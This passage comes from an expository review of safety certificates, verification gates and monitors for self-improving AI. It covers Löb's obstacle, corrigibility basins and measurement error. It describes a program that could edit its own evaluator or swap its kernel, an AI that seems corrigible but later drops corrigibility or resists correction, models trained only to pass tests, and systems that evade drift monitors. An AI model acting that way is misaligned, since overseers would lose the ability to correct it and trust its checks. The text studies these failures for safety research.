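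Gumbau Mezquita argues that issuing a new certificate at every step never amounts to a certificate of lasting safety. In that model, Φ produces the next version whether or not anyone has certified it. If a gate instead lets the next version take over only when its certificate is valid and covers the handover, the separate certificates combine by induction, as in Prajna and Jadbabaie's condition for switches between modes.

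Another approach is to restrict the edits so that one proof covers every program they can produce. An unrestricted system may eventually become almost anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes a fixed editing procedure that takes a program through every possible version with the same core if the gate accepts everything. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an analysis should track the set of edits a system can reach.

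*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of a restricted edit language. The programs are trees of logic gates that combine inputs of 0 or 1 in pairs until one output remains. With four inputs, one gate combines the first two, another combines the last two, and the root gate combines the results. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). The root starts as AND, and the agent may edit only the other gates.

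Suppose an output of 1 starts a machine, the first two inputs come from one control panel, and the last two come from another. The machine must never start while either panel's inputs are all 0. All three kinds of gate output 0 when both inputs are 0, so the lower gate for that panel sends 0 to the root. The root is an AND gate, so it outputs 0 and the machine stays off. This holds after any number of permitted edits, even if the agent keeps switching one of the lower gates between AND and OR forever. The proof also works for trees with 8, 16 or more inputs.

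Lu uses this argument to show what an agent can never learn to do under its current permissions, but the same proof serves as a safety certificate. Because the certificate covers every permitted edit, a more capable proposer doesn't weaken it. In Lu's experiments with eight inputs and every gate editable, a search that learned from counterexamples needed about 10 calls to the verifier to find the right program, compared with 1,094 for a blind search, but both could reach exactly the same 2,187 programs.

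But the certificate fails if the edit language is slightly larger. Changing the root to OR would let one panel start the machine alone. A gate that reverses its input, a constant 1, or an edit that reconnects an input from one panel to the other half of the tree could do the same. The agent must not control which edits are permitted, and every permitted edit must preserve the condition.

Edit languages in working agents are usually less restrictive. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent built on a frozen model with 9 billion weights. The agent edits its prompts and settings through fixed templates, and the software blocks changes to certain protected parts. The agent may also write arbitrary Python code to solve problems. A validation test can catch some faulty code, but a proof like Lu's would have to cover everything such code might do.

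If a system's possible actions are limited enough, a gate can even be both sound and complete. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save a task, split it into alternatives, return to an earlier point or merge two branches. For example, an agent buying one laptop for a school might authorise payment to one supplier, return to an earlier point and then choose another supplier. Restoring the saved task doesn't cancel the payment, so the gate consults a record that the agent can't alter.

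The gate lists every way to finish the task without breaking the rules and removes any that could make a required result impossible. If none remain, it returns a proof that the edit can't be made safe. The procedure always ends because each state of the task is finite. Zheng and colleagues prove that it remains exact through repeated edits and restarts. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes through its tools, so it holds whatever the agent's internal reasoning is.

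*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) includes a model in which a safety condition still holds as agents create authorised child agents. A distributed implementation remains future work.

### The Löbian obstacle

A different problem arises if the system has to trust its successors' proofs without an outside gate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in their draft paper on tiling agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Before it can build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that doing so is safe.

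The agent can't list everything its successor will do, since a more capable successor will find plans that the agent hasn't thought of. Trust therefore has to rest on general reasoning about the successor, not on predictions of its actions. Demski and colleagues call this requirement, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the *Vingean principle*. The natural argument for trusting the successor is that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true. To make this argument, the agent needs to prove statements of the form "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe".

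Löb's theorem limits how far an agent that reasons in a theory T can trust the proofs of a successor that also uses T. If T can express basic arithmetic and proves "if T proves S, then S" for a statement S, then T already proves S. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T could prove the conditional for every statement, it would also prove every false statement and be useless. This obstacle remains even if the successor's proofs are always correct and are easy to find and check.

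The simple way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. T<sub>1</sub> is T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that everything T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> adds the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can trust a successor that uses T<sub>4</sub>, because T<sub>5</sub> includes the assumption that T<sub>4</sub>'s theorems are true, and that successor can trust one that uses T<sub>3</sub>.

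The strength of the proof system is then a potential. Its value V is the number of the current system, which falls by at least 1 with each generation, and the critical level is 0. An agent that starts with T<sub>N</sub> can make N rewrites of this kind. After that, it uses T<sub>0</sub> and can't approve another successor by relying on that successor's own proofs. The agent is still safe, but it can now adopt only programs whose behaviour it can prove safe directly, such as the tank program.

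Earlier sections allowed an unlimited number of steps by making the losses shrink, but here each loss is a whole unit. A larger initial supply doesn't remove the limit either. Combining the systems T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on gives a single system, T<sub>ω</sub>, with which an agent can trust a successor at any finite level. But if the agent chooses level one billion, its successor has only a billion rewrites left. There are further levels above ω, called *ordinals*, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

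### Avoiding the descent

The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* suggests that an agent should believe its logic, L, is sound without having to prove it inside L. The agent could then trust any proof in L, whoever supplies it. A reply to the post points out that this seems to create a new system, L′, and that an agent using L′ can trust successors that use L but not successors that use L′. Each successor would therefore still need a weaker system than its predecessor.

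Demski and colleagues replace proof with expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first result is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose the same behaviour from the start. But the agent has to work out everything in advance, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

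Demski and colleagues' second result covers an agent that makes one decision at a time, and it also assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent earns $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red button twice and nothing otherwise, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and may miss the $10. Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and present the results as sketches. The theorems also concern whether an agent will want to change itself, so an agent with harmful goals could satisfy them too.

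In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questions whether agents need formal self-trust at all. People trust their own judgement because experience has shown it to be fairly reliable, and they revise it when new evidence appears. An AI could treat its successor's judgement in the same way, but it would then have an estimate instead of a proof. That estimate would have to be accurate enough for the number of rewrites the AI makes.

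Christiano expects the number of important rewrites to be small. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so there might be tens of important rewrites, not billions. If so, descending trust would be less of a limitation, because an agent that started with T<sub>100</sub> could make a hundred rewrites.

An outside gate avoids the descent in another way. Each proof in T covers only the new version's own steps and starting state, because the gate will check later versions when they are proposed. Only the designers' argument that the gate works assumes that T is sound, so the system can rewrite itself any number of times without using a weaker proof system.

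The drawback is that the system can't freely improve the gate. It may replace the checker with a faster one if it proves that the new checker accepts only what the old one would accept, since this proof doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. A checker with stronger axioms would accept proofs that the old one rejects, and the designers would have to decide again whether to trust it.

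## Choosing a potential that captures safety

A gate that checks every proof correctly can still approve harmful changes if the proofs are about the wrong property. A certificate establishes only that the potential stays at or above its critical level. Whether that makes the system safe in the ordinary sense depends on how people chose the potential, the unsafe set and the state.

### A certificate that assumes the answer

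The same construction gives a valid potential for every safe system. Let V be 1 for any state that is safe and never leads to an unsafe state, and 0 for every other state, and let the critical level be 1. Every unsafe state then has V = 0. If the system is safe, every initial state has V = 1. No step can lead from a state with V = 1 to one with V = 0, because any unsafe state reachable from the second state is also reachable from the first. V therefore meets all the conditions for a certificate.

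This certificate is valid but useless. The condition on steps holds automatically, but showing that V = 1 at the start means proving that the system is safe, which was the original problem. For programs in general, no algorithm can compute this V. Fallenstein's objection to supermartingales, that they may only restate the goal, fully applies to this certificate. For the tank program with V = 10 − x − 2a, by contrast, the starting condition is obvious and the condition on steps takes a line of algebra.

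A safe system always has an invariant set that proves it safe, namely the set of all states it can reach. But as Ratschan notes, checking this set still requires working out which states those are.

The reachable states form the smallest suitable set, and the states with V = 1 form the largest. For example, suppose a program turns x litres into 0.8x + 1 each minute, starts with at most four litres and is unsafe above eight. The smallest set contains every level below five litres, and the largest contains every level up to eight. A useful certificate describes a set between these two with a formula that people can evaluate and check, such as x ≤ 6, but the converse theorems don't guarantee such a formula.

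### Harms outside the unsafe set

The potential V = 10 − x − 2a proves that the tank never holds more than ten litres. It doesn't prove that the tank holds enough water to put out a fire, or that the pump won't overheat. If the owner also needs at least two litres in the tank at all times, the program is unsafe from the beginning because the tank starts empty.

A certificate for one unsafe set also covers any subset of it, but may fail for a larger set. The tank program never exceeds eight litres, so it stays safe if the owner decides that levels above eight are unsafe too. The program can reach 7.5 litres, however, so no certificate exists if the owner lowers the limit to seven. It is therefore safer to include too many harms in the unsafe set than too few, but doing so disqualifies some harmless systems.

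Researchers often choose narrow unsafe sets because they are easy to measure. In Scrivens's experiment on GPT-2, a change counted as unsafe only if it made the model much worse at predicting text. A model can predict text well and still write malicious code or give dangerous instructions, so a gate could apply this standard without error and approve a harmful model.

### Variables outside the state

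Suppose sediment settles in the ten-litre tank and takes up another tenth of a litre at every step. The program starts with (0, 4) and halves its constant each time, so the level approaches eight litres. After 20 steps the tank has room for only eight litres, and at step 21 it overflows. The proof that x never exceeds eight is still correct, but the conclusion that the tank never overflows is wrong because the model treats the tank's capacity as fixed.

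Adding the capacity c to the state corrects the error. The potential becomes V = c − x − 2a, which starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 at each step. With a critical level of 0, the margin lasts 20 steps, which is exactly how long the tank is safe. If the designer can't predict the sediment but knows there will always be room for eight litres, the original proof is enough.

The condition "the tank holds at most ten litres" also left out a variable, the constant a, but the inductive check failed because a was part of the model. When the model itself omits a variable, every check may succeed, and only knowledge of the real system can reveal the omission.

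Jeremy Gillen (2025) gives a larger example in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake has to promise that a new kind of ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks, drag and poor handling on the lake. Because lake tests don't show the effects of salt, rust, sand, sea life and ocean waves, the builder has to estimate them from theory and strengthen the parts accordingly.

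For a self-modifying AI, the missing variable might be its scaffold, what it has learned since its last test, or how much access people have given it. A certificate that omits these variables may be wrong about the system a year later, even if it was correct about the laboratory version.

### Adding margins or taking the smallest

Most systems can fail in more than one way, but a potential is a single number. Suppose a tank must always hold between two and eight litres, and it now holds three. It is five litres below the upper limit and one litre above the lower one, so its margins are 5 and 1. Adding them gives a potential of 6.

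If the level falls by two litres, the margins become 7 and −1. The tank now holds too little water, but the sum is still 6. The sum (8 − x) + (x − 2) is 6 at every level, so nothing the program does could lower it.

If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same potential, no critical level can separate them. A complete certificate would expose this problem, but people can miss it if they track a total without writing down the unsafe set. An average score over many tests has the same weakness, because a large gain on one test can hide a serious loss on another.

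Changing the weights doesn't help when the margins can vary independently. If the second margin counts ten times as much as the first, margins of 5 and 1 give a total of 15, but so do margins of 25 and −1.

Using the smaller margin as the potential solves the problem. For a tank that must hold between two and eight litres, V = min(8 − x, x − 2) is negative exactly when the level x is outside those limits, because a gain in one margin can't make up for a negative value in the other. At three litres, V is 1. Measuring one margin in millilitres would change the sum of the margins, but not whether the smaller one is negative.

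However, using the minimum makes the proof harder. We could show that the sum stays at 6 without knowing anything about the program, but to prove that the minimum stays safe, we have to check what the program does near each limit. The program that turns x into 0.8x + 1 takes any level between 2 and 8 litres to one between 2.6 and 7.4, so both limits hold. A system with a hundred hazards would need a hundred such checks.

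The minimum also has a kink at five litres, where the two margins are equal. Its slope changes abruptly there, so methods that need a differentiable function or a polynomial don't apply directly. A smooth alternative is to require

e<sup>−m₁</sup> + e<sup>−m₂</sup> ≤ 1,

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins. Each term exceeds 1 exactly when its margin is negative, and since neither term can be below zero, one can't cancel the other. Margins of 5 and 1 give about 0.37, which passes, while margins of 7 and −1 give about 2.72, which fails. This test is slightly too strict, because it also rejects safe states in which both margins are below 0.69.

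When a program can choose its actions, two limits may also be impossible to respect together. Suppose that each minute the program removes a fifth of the water and then adds either nothing or seven litres. It can stay below eight litres forever by never adding water, or above two litres by always adding seven. But if it starts from three litres, adding seven gives 9.4, which is too high, so it has to add nothing, which leaves 2.4. The next level is then either 8.92 or 1.92, and both are unsafe. A designer could certify this system only by finding one rule that respects both limits, and no such rule exists.

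### An invariant that permits harm

A condition can hold through every rewrite without preventing any harm. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives an example for programs that repeatedly read their own source code, simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version to run next. It calls a series of rewrites *viable* if every version before the last is a working program of this kind.

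The core of such a program, called the kernel, runs this loop. The rest of the source includes a section for arbitrary data and a block of settings, one of which determines where execution starts. Zhang and colleagues describe how to replace the kernel in three viable steps:

1. Write the new kernel into the data section, where it does not run.
2. Change the starting point, so that the next version runs the new kernel.
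3. Overwrite the old kernel, which is now inactive.

No version ever overwrites the code it is running, so the loop continues throughout.

Zhang and colleagues state this result for every possible new kernel. The new kernel is in control after the second step and has to carry out the third, so it must be able to run the loop. It may also do anything else, such as flood the floor before each round of self-improvement.

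Let V be 1 for a program that can run the loop and 0 for one that can't. V never falls along this path, and the condition V = 1 is inductive, but it doesn't rule out harm. Some harmful programs also have V = 1, so no critical level separates the initial state from the unsafe ones.

The theorem shows only that such a path exists, so a particular program might not follow it. A strict evaluator might prevent the second step, unless the program has already edited the evaluator.

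### The basin around corrigibility

An AI's ability to keep improving itself is a poor substitute for safety. *Corrigibility*, its willingness to let people correct it, is a more plausible one. Nobody can list every harm in advance, but people could deal with harms as they noticed them if the AI helped them find and repair its mistakes.

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control and makes sure all this continues.

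Christiano argues that an AI which is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent that starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences passes the distortion on, and later versions may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to know them better. Corrigible agents that start with different errors would therefore all move in the same direction, and designers would only have to make the first agent corrigible enough.

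In mathematics, a *basin of attraction* is a region from which a system moves towards a fixed destination. Christiano compares the successive versions of a corrigible AI to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam, where they could fall off at any moment.

Christiano hopes to establish corrigibility by induction but describes the argument as "not at all formal". In certificate terms, the potential is the degree of corrigibility, and the induction step is that above some critical level, each version produces a successor at least as corrigible.

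A simple model shows what the claim requires. Let d be the error in an AI's understanding of what its overseer wants, and suppose the AI helps with corrections as long as d is at most 1. Each version halves the error it inherits but may add a new error of up to e. If e is 0.1, an initial error of 1 falls to at most 0.6, then 0.4, and eventually to about 0.2. If e is 0.6, even a first version with no error may have successors with errors of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, and the third successor would no longer help with corrections. The AI is certain to stay in the basin only if e is at most 0.5, half the basin's width.

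Christiano accepts that some apparently small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin. He sees the task as designing agents whose likely successors don't have such changes. His argument also excludes an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it happens to share with its overseer, because a slight difference between their goals would turn the two into adversaries.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. In the model, this would be a sudden large value of e. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle that it explicitly considers and might reinterpret.

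Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Harms expects a basin of attraction, because an almost corrigible AI should help its creators make it more corrigible. But Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, as Christiano's approach suggests it could.

### Is there a basin around human values?

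In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai applied the same reasoning to the overseer. If it is possible to be wrong about one's own values, people may be. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or not know which new experiences and self-modifications are safe. The overseer and the AI then act together on a distorted version of the overseer's values.

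If so, the AI can be perfectly corrigible and the result may still be bad. Wei Dai argues that to conclude the result will be good, we seem to need a second basin, around the overseer's true values, so that people's own errors shrink over time. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with errors and still reach the right values. Corrigibility would then lose much of its advantage over value learning.

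One commenter guessed that both basins are broad if people are suitably careful, and described them as very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. An AI could use its best current idea of what counts as a mistake to check its reasoning. If that idea is good enough at the start, the AI may remove errors faster than it introduces them.

The simple model can represent this by tracking two errors. Suppose the AI helps only if the first error is at most 1 and the second is at most 0.01. If each version again halves both errors, it can add up to 0.5 to the first but only 0.005 to the second without exceeding these limits. The basin's width in the first direction doesn't protect against errors in the second, so safety depends on the smaller margin rather than the sum of the two, as it did with the two limits on the tank.

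Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that work on AI risk included the equivalent of at most three full-time researchers studying how people should reason about philosophy and about changes to their own values. He thought that unless that changed, a good outcome would depend on the basin happening to be thick in every direction.

Another commenter suggested that the main benefit of corrigibility is that it avoids making the wrong preferences permanent. Wei Dai answered that an overseer with bad habits of moral reasoning could still make them permanent with a corrigible AI's help. Developers might even find such habits more easily in an AI that had explicitly learned its overseer's values, because they could inspect what it had learned.

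A third commenter asked where the process would end. A corrigible AI changes the society in which its future overseers grow up, and those overseers then correct the AI. Each step might seem reasonable to people at the time, yet the series might end in an outcome that people today would reject with good reason, such as a population that only stimulates its own pleasure centres. The condition "nobody alive objects" would hold at every step but, like the working self-improvement loop, would not exclude harm.

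### When testing stops finding problems

Gillen doubts that the basin offers much help in practice. In Christiano's and Harms's versions of the argument, developers look for flaws, understand them and repair them with the AI's help. Gillen expects this process to fix every flaw that tests can reveal and then stall, leaving those that appear only under new conditions.

Developers test an AI while it has little control over its situation, has learned little from experience and hasn't thought much about improving itself. Gillen describes a later time, when the AI has helped run ten large research projects and designed improvements to itself. By then it might have discovered goals it could not realistically pursue before, or dropped habits that had made it behave well. The AI can't reliably warn developers, because it too has to guess how the new conditions will affect it.

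Repairs may also hide a flaw without fixing it. The easiest way to stop bad behaviour in a trained model is to train it against examples of that behaviour. Developers often can't tell whether this changed the underlying cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

Gillen concludes that this way of building a highly capable AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining how various designs could pass every test and later go wrong, not on an experiment. He acknowledges that someone looking for flaws may imagine implausible ones, and that nobody understands in detail how future AI systems will work.

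One commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice problems as they arose and report them before they took hold. Gillen agreed that this was possible in some cases but thought most changes would be too abrupt, just as people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replied that breaking the habit may take years, and that people often lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion, in which developers are like a pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and agreed that this sometimes works.

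They disagree partly about the size of steps. Overseers may have time to respond if corrigibility declines in many small steps before reaching the critical level. But if it can drop from high to low in a single step, they have to predict the drop, because the new version may no longer cooperate.

Another commenter argued that an AI that is uncertain about human wishes and updates its beliefs rationally will always respond to surprising corrections. Gillen answered that such an AI stops being corrigible after enough updates, once it trusts its own conclusions about human values more than new instructions. The commenter found this acceptable because by then the AI would understand those values at least as well as its overseers do. Gillen wants a system that people can still correct even if its designers made mistakes about its goals.

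The same commenter noted that every engineering field has to move from safe tests to real use, usually by extending the conditions a little at a time. The commenter thought researchers could probably solve the problem, but perhaps not in the time available. Gillen replied that this kind of extrapolation takes more theoretical understanding than the field now has.

A basin may still exist, but these arguments show that good test results are weak evidence that an AI will remain in one, because the inductive step has to hold in every state above the critical level, including states that arise only after years of use. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect that it will, but doesn't prove it.

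### What a formal version would have to define

A proof would need a state that includes the AI's creators and overseer as well as the AI, because Harms relies on the creators to make corrections and Wei Dai's question is about errors in the overseer's values. The model would have to cover what these people believe, what they can observe and how the AI influences them.

It would also need a definition of corrigibility that gives each state a number. Gillen describes three ideas behind the word. Yudkowsky originally proposed an AI that understands it may be flawed. Gillen sees no basin around that property itself, so designers would have to get it right at the first attempt. Christiano's version does what its overseer would approve of at the moment, and Harms's aims to give people power without manipulating them. An AI might score highly by one definition and poorly by another, and nobody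 yet has a reliable way to measure any of them.

"Close enough" and "small change" also need definitions. An edit that alters little of an AI's code may change its behaviour a lot. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model edited its own weights and its accuracy fell to zero. The mathematical model would have to specify which successors each version can produce, and how far each rewrite can move the AI in the directions where the basin is narrow.

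The proof would need the usual check on every permitted rewrite, and would also have to show that no state above the critical level is harmful. The basin argument doesn't cover this second part. A perfectly corrigible AI would help an overseer who wanted to flood the building, so the second part would need assumptions about the overseer as well as the AI.

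## Measuring the potential

Even a well-chosen potential is useful to a gate only if someone can measure it. For the tank, this means reading a gauge and looking up a constant in the code. For a language model, it usually means running tests and calculating a score, which is only an estimate of V.

### Leaving room for error

If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the true potential is at least the estimate minus ε. The gate can therefore keep every accepted version at or above the critical level by accepting only estimates of at least V<sub>crit</sub> + ε. With a critical level of 4 and an error of up to 0.1, the gate should accept only estimates of 4.1 or more. It will then reject some safe versions whose true potential is between 4 and 4.2.

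A fixed measurement error matters more as the margin shrinks. Suppose a system starts with a margin of 6 and loses 10% of the remaining margin at each step, as the discrete barrier rule with γ = 0.1 permits. The margin never reaches zero, so the system stays safe forever. But from step 33 the margin is below 0.2, and an estimate that is too low can fail the check. From step 39 the margin is below 0.1, and even a correct estimate fails. The gate then has to stop a system that would pass if the margin were measured perfectly.

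Better measurement can postpone this, but the number of tests required grows rapidly. Averaging over n tests typically divides the error by the square root of n. To cut the error by 10% at every step, the gate needs about 23% more tests each time, so after a hundred steps it needs 1.4 billion times as many. Designing the system so that its potential levels off at 4.2 or above is more practical, because the system can then pass the same check indefinitely.

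Many errors also have no firm upper limit. If they follow a bell curve, a buffer of four standard deviations lets through about one in 32,000 versions that are just below the critical level. Disturbances can cause a similar problem. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* that the systems they study are certain to leave the safe set eventually if disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

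A gate can do better by enlarging its buffer over time, so that the chances of a wrong acceptance at each check add up to a finite total. To keep that total below 1% when the risk at the nth check shrinks as 1/n², the buffer must be about 2.5 standard deviations at the first check, 5.7 at the thousandth and 7.7 at the millionth. This growth is slow, but the calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve even at sizes so rare that nobody has observed them.

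### Adding up losses or measuring again

A gate could also start from a known potential and subtract an estimate of each decrement. If each estimate is wrong by up to 0.01, the errors could add up to as much as 6 after 600 steps, which is the entire margin. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.24.

Measuring V afresh at each step avoids this accumulation. An instrument with an error of up to 0.1 is just as accurate at step 600, provided it works as well on later versions of the system as on the first. Each reading can be off by ten times as much as an estimate of a single decrement, but in the worst case the sum of those estimates is less accurate than a fresh reading after ten steps.

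*SAHOO* follows this principle by comparing each new answer with the starting model's answer, not with the previous one. Its "Goal Drift Index" is a weighted sum of differences in four things: meaning (weight 0.38), the statistical distribution of recent answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to match human judgements of drift on a small set of calibration tasks. The process stops if the index exceeds the threshold.

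They tested it on 189 tasks, in which a model with 8 billion weights revised its answers for up to 20 cycles:

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Mean drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The averages are all below the threshold, but only by small margins. The index had a typical uncertainty of ±0.04, so a gate that allowed for it would have to stop at about 0.40 instead of 0.44. The index also varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a task one standard deviation above the overall mean would have scored 0.455.

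More than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, and they occurred in a group of tasks whose average drift was acceptable. The index measures distance from the starting model, so it can't reveal a fault that the model had from the beginning. *SAHOO* acknowledges this limitation, and also acknowledges that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

The results are weak evidence about self-modification. Each cycle gave the model a new prompt with feedback but left its weights unchanged. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether they kept the drift low. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the process converged.

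Its long-run analysis assumes that changes in quality are independent from one cycle to the next. For example, if each cycle has a 60% chance of improvement, the chance of ten improvements in a row is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The experiment casts doubt on this assumption. Of 170 recorded drops in quality, 117 came from a single task on which the model kept switching between better and worse solutions, so a loss on that task was more likely after a gain.

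### Why the best-scoring rewrite is overrated

Random errors do more damage when a system proposes many rewrites and the gate picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 100 rewrites are equally good and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, because the gate picks the rewrite whose score has the largest upward error.

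Choosing the highest-scoring of many rewrites can defeat a buffer that works well for a single rewrite. Suppose that 100 rewrites all have a true potential of 3.9, just below the critical level of 4, and that the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the gate requires a score of 4.1, each rewrite has a 2.3% chance of passing, but the highest-scoring one has a 90% chance. A guaranteed limit on the error avoids this problem because it applies to every rewrite, including the one with the highest score.

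A gate that tracks its margin by adding up measured changes can lose the whole margin without any warning. Suppose every proposed rewrite is 0.1 worse than the current version, and the error in measuring each difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring of 100 proposals will then appear about 0.15 better. If the gate accepts one such rewrite per generation, a margin of 6 is gone after 60 generations, while the recorded margin has grown to 15.

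Real rewrites differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much. If the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the independent noise has standard deviation e, the winner's score is too high on average by

κe²/√(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected highest value among as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are rewrites. It is about 1.03 for four rewrites, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If the rewrites are equally good, s is zero and the formula gives κe, as in the first example. If s equals e, half of the winner's measured advantage over the average rewrite is real.

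Hu and Tang tested this on small language models that rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving mathematics problems. In each generation, the model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. They also scored the results on 600 problems not used for selection. When selection used only 16 problems, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

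On the bank messages, the score on 16 problems rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance. After the first generation, at most 39% of the rewrites in any setting were real improvements. The same bias appeared in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts automatically. When Hu and Tang started it from its own best result and gave it 16 problems for selection, the measured gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

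These loops reused the same problems in every generation. This offers slight protection, because a current version that was lucky on those problems is hard for a new one to beat, but the reported score is still too high. The most effective remedy was to score the first and last versions on 64 problems the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a change of a few points would take several hundred such problems.

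A gate could similarly use separate problems for its final check, but only as long as they remain separate. If the system tries again whenever a rewrite fails, the final check becomes part of the selection, and the bias returns. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and more problems of the same kind would not correct the resulting error.

### Monitors that learn the margin

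The current margin can be a misleading guide to safety for an agent that acts in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a shopping agent had a cart of seven items costing $469.89 in total. The agent could remove five items before checkout and had to bring the total below $50. One language model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99. The total fell at every step, but the two remaining items cost $118.98, which was still over the limit.

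The third removal made failure unavoidable. Before it, the agent could still have finished with two items costing $31.46. Afterwards, the cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99, so no choice of the last two removals could meet the budget. A useful potential therefore has to measure the best outcome still available rather than the current total.

Pandya and colleagues define such a potential for any agent with a measurable margin, such as the budget minus the cost of the cart or a car's distance from the nearest obstacle. For each plan the agent could follow from now on, they take the smallest margin that would ever occur. The potential is the largest of these values. If it is negative, every plan leads to failure.

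In general, nobody can compute the potential exactly, so ReGuard, a language model with 1 billion weights, estimates it from a text description of the situation. ReGuard is trained in a simulator, where the true margins are known, with rewards for actions that keep future margins high. It then monitors an agent by checking each action the agent proposes. If it estimates that an action would make failure unavoidable, it replaces that action with the one that has the highest estimated potential.

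When ReGuard chose all the actions in a simulated driving task, 77% of the trips reached the goal safely. The figure was 85% for a similar controller with direct access to the simulator's true state, and 32% for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. In the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget from seven of eight starting carts.

The driving monitor was much better at recognising safe actions than unsafe ones. It approved 99% of the actions after which its own recovery plan would succeed, but flagged only 56% of those after which the plan would fail. It tended to overestimate its ability to recover, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety gate.

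The same monitor improved the driving of three different language models without retraining, because it evaluates their actions and not their code. An agent that rewrites itself could therefore keep its old monitor, at least for the same task. But the method needs a simulator that reliably determines whether an outcome is safe, and each monitor works for only one fixed definition of safety.

### No meter for corrigibility

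Corrigibility is harder to measure than a bank balance or a distance. In an online discussion of whether a corrigible AI would stay corrigible, one participant accepted that a perfect "corrigibility-meter" would settle the question, because developers could correct the AI whenever the reading dropped, however complicated the AI was. Nobody has such a meter, because corrigibility depends on why a system acts as it does. A corrigible system and a deceptive one may take the same actions for different reasons, and any measure based on actions alone would give them the same score.

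The participant imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to let Amazonian frogs die out. This exception would rarely affect its behavior, so the AI might score above 99.9% on a test of obedience. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, so it would not be corrigible in the sense that matters.

Another participant replied that the argument for a basin doesn't require a meter, because the AI itself would watch for harmful changes. The first participant answered that learning can change the motives and concepts that the AI uses to check itself. A monitoring component that never changes might help, as might a saved earlier version that can undo later changes. Both would still need some way to recognise a loss of corrigibility.

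### Betting against a certificate

Even when people can measure B accurately, a supermartingale certificate fails if B rises on average in the real world but not in the designers' model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for detecting this while the system runs, using only one stream of observations and no model of the environment.

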